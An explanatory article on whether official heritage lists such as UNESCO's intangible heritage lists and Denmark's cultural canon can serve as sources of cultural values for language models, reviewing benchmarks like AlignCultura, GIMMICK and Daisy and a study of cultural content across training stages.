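# Official heritage lists as a source of cultural values for AI

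## What heritage lists are and what a value specification needs

A heritage list is an official register of sites, works or practices that a state or an international body recognises as heritage. The best-known lists belong to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. It keeps one for places, such as temples and old towns, and others for living practices, such as festivals, crafts and cooking. Many governments keep their own registers. In recent years, researchers have begun to build datasets and tests from these lists because they want language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to behave well in more than one culture.

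A developer who wants a model to respect another country's customs needs a written account of them. An official heritage list is an attractive source because a government has already approved it. Whether it is the right kind of account depends on how its entries come about and how the developer plans to use it.

### The intangible heritage lists

Intangible cultural heritage is, roughly, heritage that people practise rather than visit. The legal basis for listing it is a treaty that UNESCO's member states adopted in Paris on 17 October 2003. The British government later laid the text before Parliament as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2024). Article 2 defines the term as practices, representations, expressions, knowledge and skills, and associated objects and spaces, that communities, groups and sometimes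 individuals "recognize as part of their cultural heritage".

Under the Convention's definition, people also pass this heritage from one generation to the next, and it is "constantly recreated" as their surroundings and history change. It gives them "a sense of identity and continuity". The Convention considers only heritage that is compatible with human rights instruments, mutual respect among communities and sustainable development.

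Article 2 goes on to name five domains:

- oral traditions and expressions, with language as their vehicle
- the performing arts
- social practices, rituals and festive events
- knowledge and practices to do with nature and the universe
- traditional craftsmanship

UNESCO's explanatory text, which EU-LAC Museums' *Intangible Cultural Heritage domains* reproduces, describes these headings as "inclusive rather than exclusive" and allows that one practice may fall under several.

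A practice on a list is called an "element", and the decision to list it is called an "inscription". Most elements go on the Representative List, which exists to make intangible heritage visible and to encourage dialogue between cultures. Practices at risk of dying out go on the List of Intangible Cultural Heritage in Need of Urgent Safeguarding, and no element can be on both lists at once.

The lists grow every year. When the committee that runs them closed its latest session in Xiamen, China, on 5 December 2026, they held 903 elements in 161 countries, according to the official statement cited in Xinhua's *UNESCO meeting in China adds 60 elements to intangible cultural heritage lists* (2026). Of the session's 60 inscriptions, 56 went to the Representative List and three to the urgent list, while one Brazilian element moved from the urgent list to the Representative List because its prospects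 had improved. 徐 and 许 (2026), in *联合国教科文组织第21届非遗大会在福建厦门闭幕*, count five extensions of existing entries among the 56. Excluding those and the Brazilian transfer, the session added 54 elements to the previous total of 849. The new entries include Chinese cuisine, road tennis from Barbados and Singeli, a Tanzanian style of music.

### From practice to list

The Convention outlines the procedure, and the details are in the Operational Directives, a rulebook that the General Assembly of the treaty's member states adopts and amends. The steps below follow the directives in UNESCO's *Basic Texts of the 2003 Convention* (2018). UNESCO revises these texts from time to time, and CRESPIAL, a Latin American heritage centre, links to a 2024 edition on its *UNESCO Documents* page.

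The process starts with a national inventory. Article 11 requires each state to "identify and define" the elements on its territory, with the participation of communities, groups and relevant non-governmental organisations. Article 12 requires it to draw up one or more inventories and update them regularly. Each state does this "in a manner geared to its own situation", so there is no common format, and entries from different countries may look nothing alike.

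Next comes the nomination, the file in which a state proposes an element. For the Representative List the state has to show five things:

1. The element fits the definition in Article 2.
2. Inscription will help make intangible heritage visible and encourage dialogue.
3. There are measures to protect and promote the element.
4. The community concerned took part as widely as possible in the nomination and gave its "free, prior and informed consent".
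5. The element is already in a national inventory.

A nomination file is fairly modest. Time Machine's *UNESCO Intangible Cultural Heritage*, which describes the 2025 nominations for the Urgent Safeguarding List, mentions a form, evidence of community consent, an extract from the national inventory, ten photographs and a video.

An Evaluation Body then assesses the file. The Committee appoints its twelve members: six experts from states not on the Committee and six accredited non-governmental organisations. They check whether the nomination meets the criteria and recommend that the Committee inscribe the element, decline it or send the file back for more information. They review paperwork, and the directives do not include a visit to the people who practise the element.

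The Intergovernmental Committee, which has 24 member states, makes the final decision. The General Assembly elects them for four years under rules on rotation and geographical balance, and a state cannot serve two terms in a row. The Evaluation Body makes recommendations, but the Committee does not have to follow them. If a file reaches UNESCO by the 31 March deadline, the Committee decides on it around November of the following year.

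Formally, a community can do very little of this without its government. Only a state can draw up the inventory that the Convention requires or submit a nomination. Under Article 16 the Committee acts "upon the proposal of the States Parties concerned", and Article 17 has similar wording for the urgent list. A village that wants its festival on the Representative List has to persuade a ministry first. The state can also withdraw the nomination at any point before the Committee examines it.

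Heritage in extreme danger is a partial exception. Another state, the community itself or an advisory organisation may bring such a case to the Committee's attention, but the state concerned is then usually invited to nominate it.

Communities do have a right to be involved, but its strength varies from article to article. Article 11 makes their participation part of the state's duty to identify heritage. The duty is weaker under Article 15, which covers safeguarding more generally and requires the state only to "endeavour to ensure" the widest possible participation. The consent requirement for nominations gives a community something closer to a veto, provided that the people who sign represent it.

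The last stage, the Committee's decision, seems to filter out few nominations. Xinhua's *What to know about UNESCO intangible cultural heritage meeting in China's Xiamen* (2026) reported 64 nominations before the Committee, which then made 60 inscriptions. Most of the selection presumably happens earlier, when states choose what to nominate.

### Places, national registers and statistics

The World Heritage List is older and more famous, and it is based on a different treaty, from 1972. It covers places such as monuments, city centres, landscapes and nature reserves. After a session in Busan, South Korea, in July 2026, it had 1,273 sites in 173 countries, according to QNA's *With Qatari Participation, UNESCO World Heritage Committee Inscribes 25 New Sites*.

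The World Heritage List is also decided by a committee of states, which has 21 members and takes advice from expert bodies. IUCN's *48th session of the World Heritage Committee* describes the conservation union's role as official adviser on nature. ICOMOS, the International Council on Monuments and Sites, advises on cultural sites, and its panel spent nine days in November 2025 on 26 cultural and mixed nominations for the Busan session. An entry on a cathedral is a good source for what experts admire in the building but not for how people in that town expect their neighbours to behave, so the list has only a limited bearing on values.

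National inventories vary by state, and some are far larger than UNESCO's lists. According to Xinhua's explainer, China has more than 100,000 representative items across its 56 ethnic groups and over 90,000 officially recognised bearers, the people who practise a tradition and pass it on. After the Xiamen session, China has 46 entries on UNESCO's lists and register of good safeguarding practices, more than any other country had before the session. A developer who works only from the international lists therefore sees a tiny fraction of what the Chinese state has recorded.

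A cultural canon is a government-backed selection of works said to represent a nation's culture. The 2003 Convention does not require one, and its rules on community consent do not apply to canons. While an inventory is meant to record what people practise, a canon contains the works that a government, or the experts it appoints, would like the nation to know, which makes it a more open statement of what they think is valuable.

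The fourth kind of classification, UNESCO's Framework for Cultural Statistics, is a guide to counting cultural activity, not a heritage list. It is meant for ministries and statistical offices. The first version dates from 1986. The UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *2009 UNESCO Framework for Cultural Statistics (FCS)* (2009) replaced it, partly to take account of new technology and intangible heritage, and UNESCO launched a third version in Barcelona in September 2025.

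UNESCO's framework for culture statistics has quite a narrow purpose. *2025 UNESCO Framework for culture statistics* (Deloumeaux, 2025), a presentation from the UNESCO institute responsible for the framework, lists among its benefits that it "defines culture for statistical purposes". One part of the new framework sets out concepts and scope. The other matches cultural activity to the standard international codes for industries, traded goods, occupations, household spending and time use. Statisticians can use these codes to calculate how many people in a country work in publishing, or what households spend on concerts.

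The framework's domains were drawn up for a different purpose, but they matter here because anyone sorting test questions into categories might use them as a ready-made outline of culture. Slides from Statistics Denmark on the 2009 version begin with UNESCO's broad 2001 definition of culture, which includes "value systems, traditions and beliefs". The domains that follow have names such as "performance and celebration", "visual arts and crafts" and "books and press", and none is devoted to values. Deloumeaux's list of future work still includes better tools for measuring the social dimension of culture.

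### Value specification and cultural alignment

A value specification is any text, dataset or set of rules from which developers, or a model, take the values that should guide the model's behaviour. Cultural alignment is the narrower aim of making a model's answers fit the norms and values of a particular group. A developer with this aim needs a value specification for that group and a source for its content.

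A heritage list could supply that content in three ways, which the new entry on Chinese cuisine can illustrate. According to Xinhua, the nomination covers everything from choosing ingredients to sharing meals and observing dining etiquette. In a hypothetical example, the file describes guests who wait for the eldest person at the table to begin.

The developer could turn this into a written rule in the model's instructions, such as "when you advise on a formal meal in China, recommend that guests wait for the eldest to start". Rules are easy to inspect and change, but somebody has to write one for every situation that matters.

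Or the developer could write hundreds of questions about Chinese meals, with answers that reflect the custom, and train the model until its answers resemble them. The model may then apply the custom in situations the examples don't cover. It may also apply the custom where it doesn't belong, which is harder to spot than a bad rule.

The third use is as a test. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score and compare models. An item might ask who starts eating first at a Chinese banquet and offer four answers. Testing does not change the model, but developers tend to work towards the tests that others judge them by, so a benchmark can become a value specification without anyone intending it.

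The file in the example describes what people do. In the first two routes, the developer turns that description into a rule or training answers about what the model should recommend. It is easy to miss that the developer has supplied the "should". Doing so may be reasonable for table manners, but it needs more justification for a ritual that assigns different roles to men and women.

The test mostly measures knowledge, which is a different weakness. A model can answer every question about the festival of Deepavali correctly and still give tactless advice to a Hindu family.

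### Six questions for any source of values

Besides heritage lists, developers could draw on opinion surveys, legal codes, ethnographic research or direct consultation with the people concerned. The same six questions are worth asking of each source.

1. Who has authority over it? Somebody decides what goes in, and the model's users inherit that decision. For the intangible heritage lists it is largely states, with communities holding a right of consent. The statistical framework had a more technical public. Deloumeaux reports 96 responses to the 2024 consultation on its revision, 67 of them from member states, and nearly half of the member-state respondents were from Europe and North America, against 6% from Africa.

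2. Does it state norms at all? A norm is a standard for how people ought to act. None of the five criteria for the Representative List asks a state to write down the rules by which practitioners live. Some files may contain such rules anyway, particularly for rituals and social practices, but a developer would have to go and look for them.

3. Whom does it cover? A country's presence on a list is weak evidence about the people in it. One element may belong to a single valley and another, like Chinese cuisine, to more than a billion people. The Committee also caps the number of files it will examine in each cycle, though it gives priority to states with nothing inscribed. Then there is the matter of whom the model should apply an entry to: people who live in the country, people who write in its language, or only people who say that the tradition is theirs.

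4. How current is it? A nomination is well over a year old by the time of inscription, and the practice goes on changing afterwards. UNESCO accepts this, and its ethical principles say that authenticity should not be a concern in safeguarding. States do have to report periodically on how they apply the Convention. In June 2026 the General Assembly provisionally approved changes to the directives for a single global reporting system with simpler forms, as UNESCO (2026) informed governments in a circular letter. Whether simpler forms will mean fresher information about individual elements is hard to say.

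5. How does it record dissent? People who share a tradition often disagree about it. A survey can report that 60% hold one view and 40% another. A nomination has to contain evidence that the community agreed, and the criteria do not ask for the views of anyone who objected. A model trained on such files would have little reason to suspect that there had been an argument.

6. How do mistakes get corrected? Under the 2018 directives a state can ask the Committee to extend an inscription to further communities, to reduce it, to rename the element or to move it to the other list. The Committee removes an element that no longer meets the criteria. None of this reaches a model that has already learned from the old entry. For that, a developer has to notice the change and then correct the rule, the training data or the test.

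## How official lists are turned into data for language models

Researchers have so far used official heritage sources mainly to build benchmarks. A source can provide the practices and facts that the questions cover, categories for sorting questions drawn from elsewhere, or the standard for deciding which answers are correct. Researchers may describe a dataset as "grounded" in UNESCO when it uses UNESCO material for only one of these purposes. For a value specification, the standard of correctness matters most, because whoever sets it decides how a model ought to respond.

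### UNESCO's categories, a language model's answers

Of these projects, *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) comes closest to a value specification but takes the least from UNESCO. Although it aims to evaluate cultural alignment "in line with UNESCO's principles of cultural diversity", it uses nine domains from the Framework for Cultural Statistics, UNESCO's guide for statistical offices that count cultural activity. These domains divide into 46 subdomains.

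Their prompts, the questions and requests that a user might put to a model, came from an earlier dataset called Cultural Kaleidoscope. They started with about 30,000 and proceeded as follows:

1. Mistral-7B, a small open model, read each prompt next to the UNESCO framework and assigned it to one or more domains. This step produced 1,359 labelled prompts.
2. Where a domain had fewer than 100 prompts, another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote extra ones. After the researchers had removed near-duplicates, 1,769 prompts remained.
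3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote up to three answers to each prompt. The UNESCO label was optional here, and the researchers supplied it only if a prompt was ambiguous.
4. Llama-3.1-8B marked each answer as a pass or fail for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. An answer had to pass on all three. If every answer failed, Llama explained why and GPT-4.1 tried again, at most twice.

In the end, 1,500 prompts had an approved answer and 269 did not. The researchers set aside 80% of the 1,500 for training, so the dataset could be used to change a model's behaviour as well as test it.

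The values enter at the fourth step, where Llama judged helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, a widely used shorthand for how an AI assistant should behave. Its instructions included a check for "culturally insensitive" material, so a model with eight billion parameters decided what counted as insensitive. Kashyap and colleagues acknowledge that Llama had no special training as a judge of these qualities, though they think its general training prepares it well enough. They also compared Mistral's sorting with human judgement on 100 prompts, where Mistral reached 81.6% accuracy and the people 84.6%. This result is reassuring about the labels, which have little to do with what the answers recommend.

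One of their examples is the question "Should alcohol be served at all family gatherings?" Their preferred answer is that practices vary and that a respectful approach considers cultural, religious and personal preferences. This seems like sensible advice for a question that mentions no country, but it doesn't describe any particular community's custom. A family that never serves alcohol would get the same advice as one that always does. The advice also isn't based on any UNESCO text.

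The categories affect what the dataset covers. The framework includes most things that a statistician might count as culture, so there are prompts under video games, blogs and zoos. The two festival headings, "festivals" and "festivals and markets", hold 771 of the 1,500 samples, while opera, musical instruments and historical sites have one each. Kashyap and colleagues attribute this to the long tail of the UNESCO taxonomy. That seems wrong, because the taxonomy is only a list of headings, and the imbalance comes from the number of prompts under each one.

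They then tested models on the dataset. An automated judge measured helpfulness by how often each model's answer was the better one, a second model counted unsafe answers, and an honesty score combined truthfulness with informativeness. CulturePark, which had extra training on cultural material, won 80.1% of its comparisons and gave unsafe answers 9.4% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a general model, scored 73.3% and 14.5%. Claude 3 Opus, a larger commercial model from 2024, did slightly better than CulturePark, with 81.3% and 8.9%. The combined scores, 49 for CulturePark and 50 for Claude, are low because of the arithmetic. The printed figures fit a formula that adds helpfulness and honesty, subtracts the unsafe rate and divides by three, so a perfect model would get only 67.

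The error analysis is more informative. Kashyap and colleagues looked for stereotyping, treating a diverse culture as uniform, excessive caution and applying a custom in the wrong setting. At least one of these errors appeared in 36.4% of CulturePark's samples and 54.9% of Qwen's. CulturePark's most common error was treating a culture as uniform. The researchers concede that their approach is "insufficient for fully capturing intra-cultural diversity and contested norms", and that automated scoring may also miss contested norms. This is a large concession because developers most need to know what a model should say when people in a community disagree about a custom. If everyone agrees, the model needs little more than information about the custom.

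### The list as subject and answer key

*GIMMICK Globally Inclusive Multimodal Multitask Cultural Knowledge Benchmarking* (Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) uses UNESCO's intangible heritage lists much more extensively. UNESCO publishes the lists as open data, with a description, countries, photographs and videos for each element. The researchers, at the University of Hamburg, built six tasks from 728 elements in 144 countries, mostly for models that can process images. In the central task, a model has to answer a question about a photograph.

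GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, drafted the questions. It received each photograph together with UNESCO's description of the element, and it produced 17,369 pairs of questions and answers. An automatic filter then threw out a pair for any of these reasons:

- the question contained a word such as "could", "should" or "maybe"
- the answer was too abstract to show in a picture
- the answer did not appear, word for word, in UNESCO's description

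This left 9,900 pairs. Eighteen trained annotators from a range of cultural backgrounds assessed 4,114 pairs and approved 2,826. Five of them then reviewed the approved pairs and kept the 2,233 on which they agreed.

Each filter makes sense for a fair quiz, since questions with "should" invite opinions and answers taken straight from the source are easy to mark. Together, however, the filters exclude nearly everything that bears on values. The instructions to GPT-4o listed "Solidarity", "Cooperation" and "Community" among the answers to avoid, yet UNESCO uses words like these in its descriptions to explain why a practice matters to people.

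The effect is visible in the subject labels that GPT-4o gave the final questions as it wrote them. There are 390 questions on traditions, 241 on rituals, 155 on instruments and 96 on food. Only 13 are about customs, and there is no label for values. Schneider and colleagues nevertheless include "emotions and values" among the areas their tasks span. The festivals and rituals in the data may involve emotions and values, but these are hard to see in the questions.

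The 31 models date from around 2024, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4o did best on the photograph questions, with 25.44% right overall and 31.58% for Western Europe and North America. The largest open models averaged 24.04% on Western questions and 9.32% on those about sub-Saharan Africa. Commercial models answered 30% of the food questions correctly but only 8% of those about rituals. Scores were far higher when models had to pick an element's country from a list, with the larger models at around 90%. Schneider and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about any single country, because each has only about 15 photograph questions.

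Using GPT-4o to write the questions is awkwardly circular, because the benchmark showed that the model did better on Western heritage than on other heritage, and the same gap could have affected what it asked about. Schneider and colleagues raise this problem. They gave the model UNESCO's text and had people check the questions, but they accept that some may still offend.

### A canon as a list of topics

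A dataset can take its subjects from a national canon and its facts from another source. Denmark's 2006 canon contains 108 works of architecture, art, design, film, literature, music and theatre, which expert committees selected for the Danish culture ministry. In *Daisy*, Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) looked up each work on Wikipedia and gave the page to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which wrote five questions with short answers in Danish for each page. A native speaker with a background in anthropology then approved or corrected every question and answer.

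The result is 741 questions, more than five per canon entry, because some entries include several works, such as four revue songs. A few works were left out because they had no usable page. Typical questions ask who wrote a certain hymn, who designed the Panton chair, or when the Sun Chariot, a Bronze Age sculpture, was found.

The Danish state decided what the test is about, while Wikipedia's volunteers supplied the content and most of the answer key. The instructions to Gemma also prohibited questions about the canon itself. This is reasonable in a test about works of art, but it removes the one clear value judgement in the source, that these 108 works deserve a special place in Danish memory. A model could answer every question correctly without any information about why the committees chose these works.

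Nielsen and colleagues scored answers by how many words they shared with the key. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the key, and recall is the share of the key's words that appear in the model's answer. The main score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect answer scores 1. The best of five open models, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 0.268, followed by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with 0.211. The weakest, GPT-OSS-20B, averaged 0.112. None of these is among today's strongest systems.

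Some of the shortfall may come from how names are written. The instructions for writing the answer key required full names, such as "Nikolaj Frederik Severin Grundtvig", while the models were told to name people as Danish texts usually do. If the key has the full name and a model answers "N.F.S. Grundtvig", the scoring program removes the full stops and compares "NFS Grundtvig" with the key. Only "Grundtvig" matches, which is one of the model's two words and one of the key's four. Precision is therefore 1/2, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 1/3, even though Danes would accept the answer. It would be useful to know how many of the 741 questions this affects.

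Nielsen and colleagues call the canon a "contestable, partial" version of Danish culture, although they consider it a better basis than the citizenship test. They present Daisy as a measure of knowledge about the canon and don't claim it measures more than that. The scores show little about how Danes live or what they expect of one another.

### Scholars as the standard

Heritage professionals had a bigger role in *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They drew partly on UNESCO and ICOMOS documents to divide cultural heritage into five categories and 17 aspects, from intangible heritage to conservation methods and law. For each task, the professionals picked three to five keywords, ChatGPT turned them into questions, and the professionals edited the results. This produced 1,066 tasks, some requiring facts and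 others an opinion, an inference or an explanation.

Five open models with six to eight billion parameters answered each task ten times, in no more than 70 words. GPT-4o then judged the answers and was confident about roughly 30% of them. The professionals checked a sample of those and assessed the other 70% themselves in two independent rounds, with a group discussion whenever the rounds disagreed. Bu and colleagues give the team's size as 17 in one place and 13 in another.

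The main finding is that over 65% of the texts showed "value misalignment". The term covers eight different faults, several of which are plain errors, so the figure does not measure how often the models conflicted with somebody's values. The most common fault was an answer too general to address the question, followed by wrong details such as dates. A model that admitted it did not know also counted as misaligned, with the fault labelled a "knowledge gap".

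The professionals rated how serious each fault was, from one to five. Overly general answers, the most common fault, were rated least serious, at 2.76, while wrong details scored 4.47. Many vague answers were to be expected from such small models with a limit of 70 words. The 65% figure is better evidence that small models were unreliable on specialist questions than that they held the wrong values.

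A few examples do involve values. One model's output covered an American museum's purchase of its Benin Bronzes but played down the fact that British forces had looted them. Another model's output presented the removal of a Confederate general's statue as a step towards racial justice, without mentioning that some people see such removals as erasing Southern history.

One example is Erlitou, an archaeological site in China that some scholars connect with the late Xia dynasty and others more closely with the early Shang. The model presented the link to the Xia as established. Bu and colleagues criticized it for omitting the dispute, not for picking the wrong dynasty. By their standard, a good answer reports that scholars disagree, but such an answer can't earn credit on a quiz with one correct answer per question.

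Bu and colleagues' dataset relies heavily on officially recognised heritage. They say that most of the heritage in it is Asian, and that the examples from elsewhere come largely from internationally recognised sources such as the World Heritage List. Less publicised local traditions hardly appear.

Only in GIMMICK does an official text settle which answers are right:

| Project | What the official source supplied | Where the content came from | Who or what settled the right answer |
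|---|---|---|---|
| AlignCultura, by Kashyap and colleagues | Categories | An earlier prompt dataset, Llama and GPT-4.1 | Llama, applying general rules for AI assistants |
| GIMMICK, by Schneider and colleagues | Content, regional categories and standard of correctness | UNESCO's descriptions and images | The wording of UNESCO's descriptions |
| Daisy, by Nielsen and colleagues | The choice of topics | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, with corrections by one annotator |
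| Heritage study, by Bu and colleagues | Some of the categories | Professionals' keywords and ChatGPT | Heritage professionals, after a first pass by GPT-4o |

### One entry, from description to answer

GIMMICK best shows what happens to an entry when it is turned into data, because it stays closest to the official text. One example in Schneider and colleagues' paper is Fichee-Chambalaalla, the New Year festival of the Sidama people in Ethiopia.

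UNESCO's description of the festival is about 200 words long. It begins with an oral tradition about a married woman who visited her parents once a year and brought them buurisame, a dish made from false banana, milk and butter. Astrologers work out the date, and everyone takes part regardless of age, gender or status. On the first day, children go from house to house, and the neighbours serve them buurisame. Parents teach the tradition to their children, and women in particular teach their daughters and other girls hairdressing and how to prepare the dish.

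One sentence is about conduct. During the festival, clan leaders advise people to work hard, to respect and support their elders, and not to cut down indigenous trees, beg, be idle, give false testimony or steal.

The test item pairs a photograph of the celebration with the question "What festival are the people in the image celebrating?" The correct answer is "Fichee-Chambalaalla". The item uses only the festival's name from the entry and leaves out the story, the food, the astrologers and the advice.

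Schneider and colleagues don't print a model's reply to this item, but under their scoring rule a reply is correct if it begins with the answer in the key. "Fichee-Chambalaalla" would therefore be correct and "the Sidama New Year" would not, even though a visitor might find the second answer more useful. The researchers also used GPT-4o as a more lenient marker, which raised the scores but left the regional pattern much the same.

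Nielsen and colleagues print several real replies from models. When asked who wrote *Telegrafgalop*, a piece of dance music, Llama 3.3 correctly named Hans Christian Lumbye. Gemma 3 named Carl Nielsen, a much more famous Danish composer, and Mistral's model named B.S. Ingemann. These replies differ only on a matter of fact.

The Sidama item is fairly typical of the six printed examples, which were chosen at random, one from each UNESCO region. All six answers are names: a festival, a dance, a lute, a drinking straw, a region of Portugal and the title "Cherry Queen". The straw comes from the entry on terere, a cold herbal drink from Paraguay. According to the description, preparing the drink is an intimate ritual with "a series of pre-established codes". A developer interested in manners might have found those codes useful, but the description does not explain them and the question is about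 the straw.

Part of the clan leaders' advice could have been used in the photograph questions. "What do clan leaders advise people not to cut down?" contains no forbidden word, and the answer, "indigenous trees", appears in the description and is easy to photograph. Respect for elders would probably have been rejected as too abstract, and any question that began "What should a Sidama person do" would have been rejected immediately.

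In another of the six tasks, a model describes an element, and GPT-4o scores the description from 0 to 100 against UNESCO's full text. A model might score slightly higher by mentioning the clan leaders' advice, but it would still be reporting the advice rather than acting on it.

### Where the "should" comes from

The sentence about the clan leaders is the only one in the Sidama entry that contains instructions, and it reports who gives this advice, to whom and on what occasion. UNESCO does not recommend that people follow the advice, let alone that software enforce it.

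Suppose a Sidama farmer asks a chatbot for help clearing native trees to plant coffee. The chatbot could mention that clan leaders advise against felling them, urge the farmer to leave them alone, or refuse to help. The entry supports the first response. It doesn't settle whether either of the others would be right, and a developer who wants them has to justify them on other grounds.

The sentence about hairdressing and cooking is riskier. If a developer treated it as a model of proper Sidama behaviour, the resulting chatbot could easily suggest cooking lessons only for daughters.

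The same difficulty is more serious in UNESCO's entry on the Gada system, a traditional form of government among the Oromo, also in Ethiopia. Schneider and colleagues reproduce this entry as well. It describes Gada as "a mechanism for enforcing moral conduct" and mentions that oral historians teach "rules of conduct", but it gives none of the rules. It does specify that membership is open to men whose fathers are members, and that women are consulted on decisions about protecting women's rights. This may be an accurate description, but using it to instruct a model that answers Oromo users' questions about politics would mean taking sides on the role of women.

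Two of the four projects, GIMMICK and Daisy, test knowledge of facts. They express a value only in the sense that somebody thought these facts worth knowing. Models trained to do well on them would mostly get better at names and dates.

AlignCultura specifies only the general values of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, as GPT-4.1 and Llama interpreted them. Kashyap and colleagues usually generated the answers without the UNESCO label. Replacing the UNESCO domains with a library's subject headings would therefore change the mix of topics but probably leave many of the answers the same.

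The heritage study by Bu and colleagues also applies norms, in this case those of professional historians and curators, who want accuracy, caution about disputed claims and a fair account of opposing views. These are good rules for a model that talks about heritage, but the people who own the heritage live by different ones.

None of the four projects takes a rule of conduct from a heritage list and checks whether a model follows it, so a developer who tried this would be doing something new. The projects' scores therefore can't show whether official lists work as a source of values.

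### How much cultural material survives training

Such a developer would also have to consider the rest of the training data. In the first stage, called pretraining, a language model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Several smaller stages follow. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests and good answers, and in alignment training, from judgements about which answers are better. Developers also train many models on worked problems, mostly in mathematics and code, to improve their reasoning.

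Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, measured how much cultural material there is at each stage. The researchers, at Cohere Labs, had a language model label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by cultural content, subject, place and type of task. They took one widely used public dataset to represent each main stage:

| Training stage | Dataset | Share of samples with cultural content |
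|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX, a web corpus | 65% |
| Instruction tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12% |
| Alignment | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

(AlignCultura's dataset is also called CulturaX, but the two have nothing to do with each other.)

Cultural content falls steeply after pretraining, but it makes up a larger share of the alignment set than of the instruction set, so the decline from stage to stage is less consistent than Sahu and colleagues describe. The decline is mainly due to the choice of subjects. Nearly 90% of the reasoning samples are mathematics, which has little cultural content.

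The comparison is uneven because the researchers labelled whole documents for pretraining but only the users' prompts for the later stages. A long web page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request is, so part of the drop may come from the method. However, they left code out of the instruction data before labelling it, which makes the 12% higher than it would otherwise be. Human annotators also found the labels hard to apply. Their agreement on the cultural label ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The drop from 65% to less than 1% is too big to come from these problems alone, but small differences between datasets should carry little weight.

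As Sahu and colleagues added languages to their samples, the cultural material covered more places, but its overall share soon stopped rising. How people had made a dataset mattered more than how many languages it included. In the Aya Dataset, which a large international community wrote by hand, 68% of samples had cultural content, even though the dataset is used for instruction tuning.

The kind of cultural material in the data matters as much as the amount. The labels separated cultural knowledge from social dynamics, preferences and bias, and another label covered general references such as food and holidays. Knowledge and general references made up the largest part of the cultural material in every dataset. Sahu and colleagues think this helps explain why models do better on cultural trivia than on tests of unspoken preferences and social behaviour. If they are right, adding many questions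 in the style of GIMMICK or Daisy would supply more of the cultural material that is already most common in the data.

They also tried two remedies on a small model with 3.35 billion parameters. The first was further training on only the cultural part of an instruction dataset, about 475,000 samples. This raised the score on NormAd, a test about social norms, by only 0.2 percentage points and lowered the score on a mathematics test by five.

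For the second remedy, Sahu and colleagues kept the full dataset of 3.1 million samples and attached the labels as markers, so that the model could learn which place, subject and kind of culture each sample concerned. Compared with the same training without markers, the NormAd score rose by eight points, from 65.4 to 73.4, and the score on a test of social bias rose by six. The markers also covered subject, task and language, so these gains can't be attributed to the cultural label alone. On BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural facts, the score fell by one point, so a developer who used only that test would have concluded that the markers did slight harm.

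## The case for official lists

People who favour official lists as cultural material for AI differ in how much they claim for them. The most modest claim is that the lists are good places to find facts. A more ambitious one is that they are the most legitimate public record of what a people values. The strongest is that a state has the right to decide which values its models follow, and that an official list records its decision. The more ambitious claims need more assumptions, and evidence can settle only some of them.

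### Lists as a source of facts

A chatbot that helps Danish schoolchildren should know who wrote the country's best-known hymns. This doesn't require anyone to agree that the hymns are good or that Danes ought to sing them. On the modest view, a developer takes only names, dates and descriptions from an official list. Nielsen and colleagues use Denmark's cultural canon in much this way for their Daisy test.

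They want such a test because schools, museums and public services increasingly use language models, and only about six million people speak Danish. Without one, developers elsewhere may never notice what their models get wrong about Denmark.

A model may need a list even when the facts are already on the web. The models in the Daisy study had almost certainly trained on Danish Wikipedia, yet they did badly on questions taken from it. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that facts about a small country are a weak signal in an enormous training set, so a model may have seen them without being able to retrieve them. They haven't separated retrieval from memorisation, which would take material newer than the models' training data. But if they are right, adding more web text may not help much. Somebody then has to choose which facts deserve extra attention, and a canon or an inventory is a ready-made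 selection.

This version assumes that the facts are correct, which anyone can check, and that they are worth knowing. Nielsen and colleagues argue that because Danish schools teach the canon, familiarity with it is "genuine cultural competence rather than obscure trivia". That is doubtful for their questions about the dimensions of an artwork or the number of notes in a piece of music. So far only models have taken the test, but it would be easy to give it to a few hundred Danes. If most of them fail a question, it probably doesn't measure competence.

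The modest version also assumes that teaching a model these facts won't change the advice it gives. Developers can test this by comparing the model's advice before and after the training. In the small experiment at Cohere Labs, extra training on cultural material barely changed a score on social norms. That is mildly reassuring, although individual answers can change while the score stays the same.

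These are modest demands, and the claim mostly succeeds, but it leaves a developer without a source of values.

### Lists as a legitimate record

The middle version starts from the fact that somebody has to select the material. Whoever signs up does this for a crowdsourced dataset, and whoever writes the scraping program does it for a scraped one. Nielsen and colleagues argue that the canon's "official status and broad expert consensus provide legitimacy and representativeness" that such datasets can't match. They add that its makers meant it as a reference work, that it covers many art forms and more than three thousand years, and that it is established in Danish education.

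Their main comparison is with DaKultur, an earlier study in which 63 people from varied backgrounds wrote prompts about Danish culture and accepted or rejected the models' answers. Nielsen and colleagues think many prompts show confusion about what culture is. One asks what Danes order at a café, which invites a stereotype. Another, which they regard as a legal or practical question, asks whether people may pick mushrooms in the forest. A third asks what Danish families are like, and any short answer must ignore differences of class, region and generation.

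They also reject the Danish citizenship test as a benchmark, partly because its answers circulate online and partly because it measures the civic knowledge that the state wants from new citizens. The test is just as official as the canon, so official status alone can't make the canon suitable. Much of the argument rests on the canon's content and purpose.

Some of the rejected prompts are closer to what a value specification should include. Whether one may pick mushrooms, for example, is a question about conduct, which a list of artworks doesn't cover.

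UNESCO's intangible heritage lists have a better claim to legitimacy than a canon. A treaty established them, and entries require expert review and community consent. An outsider who thinks an entry is wrong can find out which government proposed it and on what grounds, while someone who objects to a line in a scraped dataset usually has nobody to complain to.

Supporters can also point out that a model without a list still has values. Nielsen and colleagues cite research showing that the major commercial models reflect American or broadly Western assumptions, and they argue that giving up on measuring culture would leave those assumptions in place. An imperfect list is therefore worth using if it is better than what the model has already absorbed.

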